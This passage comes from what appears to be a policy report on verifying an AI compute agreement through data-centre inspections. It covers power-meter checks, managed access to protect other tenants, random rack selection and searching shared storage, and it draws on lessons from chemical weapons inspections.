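Only a visit can establish what is physically in the building. Inspectors in B can count chips, follow cables and look for unconnected storage drives. They can also check that the seals and meters are intact and that a machine reported as switched off really is off.

The two methods work best together. For instance, the team in A could pick a rack on the spot and ask the lab to pause a job on it while colleagues in B watched the rack's power meter. If the reading did not fall, either the lab's records were wrong or something else was running there. A few such tests would show whether the records could be trusted. If so, the inspectors could then do most of their work from A.

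### Protecting the other tenants

The data centres in B and C also serve customers unconnected to the inspection. Managed access, the Convention's system of negotiated limits, could protect them. British trial inspections of government sites suggest that this is usually possible. Tucker records the lesson that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

In B, the provider could show which racks the lab was using when the order took effect. Inspectors would examine those racks fully. For the other racks, they might see only serial numbers, power use and a code for each customer, and then choose a few at random for a closer look. The provider should not clear other customers' work from a rack before the inspectors have chosen it, because that could also remove the lab's work.

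Random selection also has limits here because, according to Tucker, it works best when the places look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Racks of identical chips fit that description, but a mixed hall of AI chips, ordinary servers and storage does not. Several experts at the workshop favored letting inspectors walk through the whole building before choosing what to inspect. The draft agreement would reduce the problem by asking countries not to put AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers.

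The storage system in C is harder to inspect, because files from many customers may be on the same drives. Inspectors could not seal or remove a drive without affecting the other customers. The provider would have to extract the lab's files, with an inspector checking the commands, and leave the rest unread. This method would miss any file the lab had hidden in another customer's account. Inspectors would need separate evidence, such as a record of a transfer between the two accounts, before they could ask to open the second account.

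Software could search the other customers' files without showing them to anyone, but chemical inspectors have had trouble with a similar idea. Their instruments can run "blinding" software that hides part of each result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns only whether a banned substance is present and, as Tucker notes, cannot tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine is working. The workshop preferred to run the full analysis in front of the inspected state. For AI, the provider could plant a known test file before the search and then watch it run, and the inspectors could check that the software found the file.
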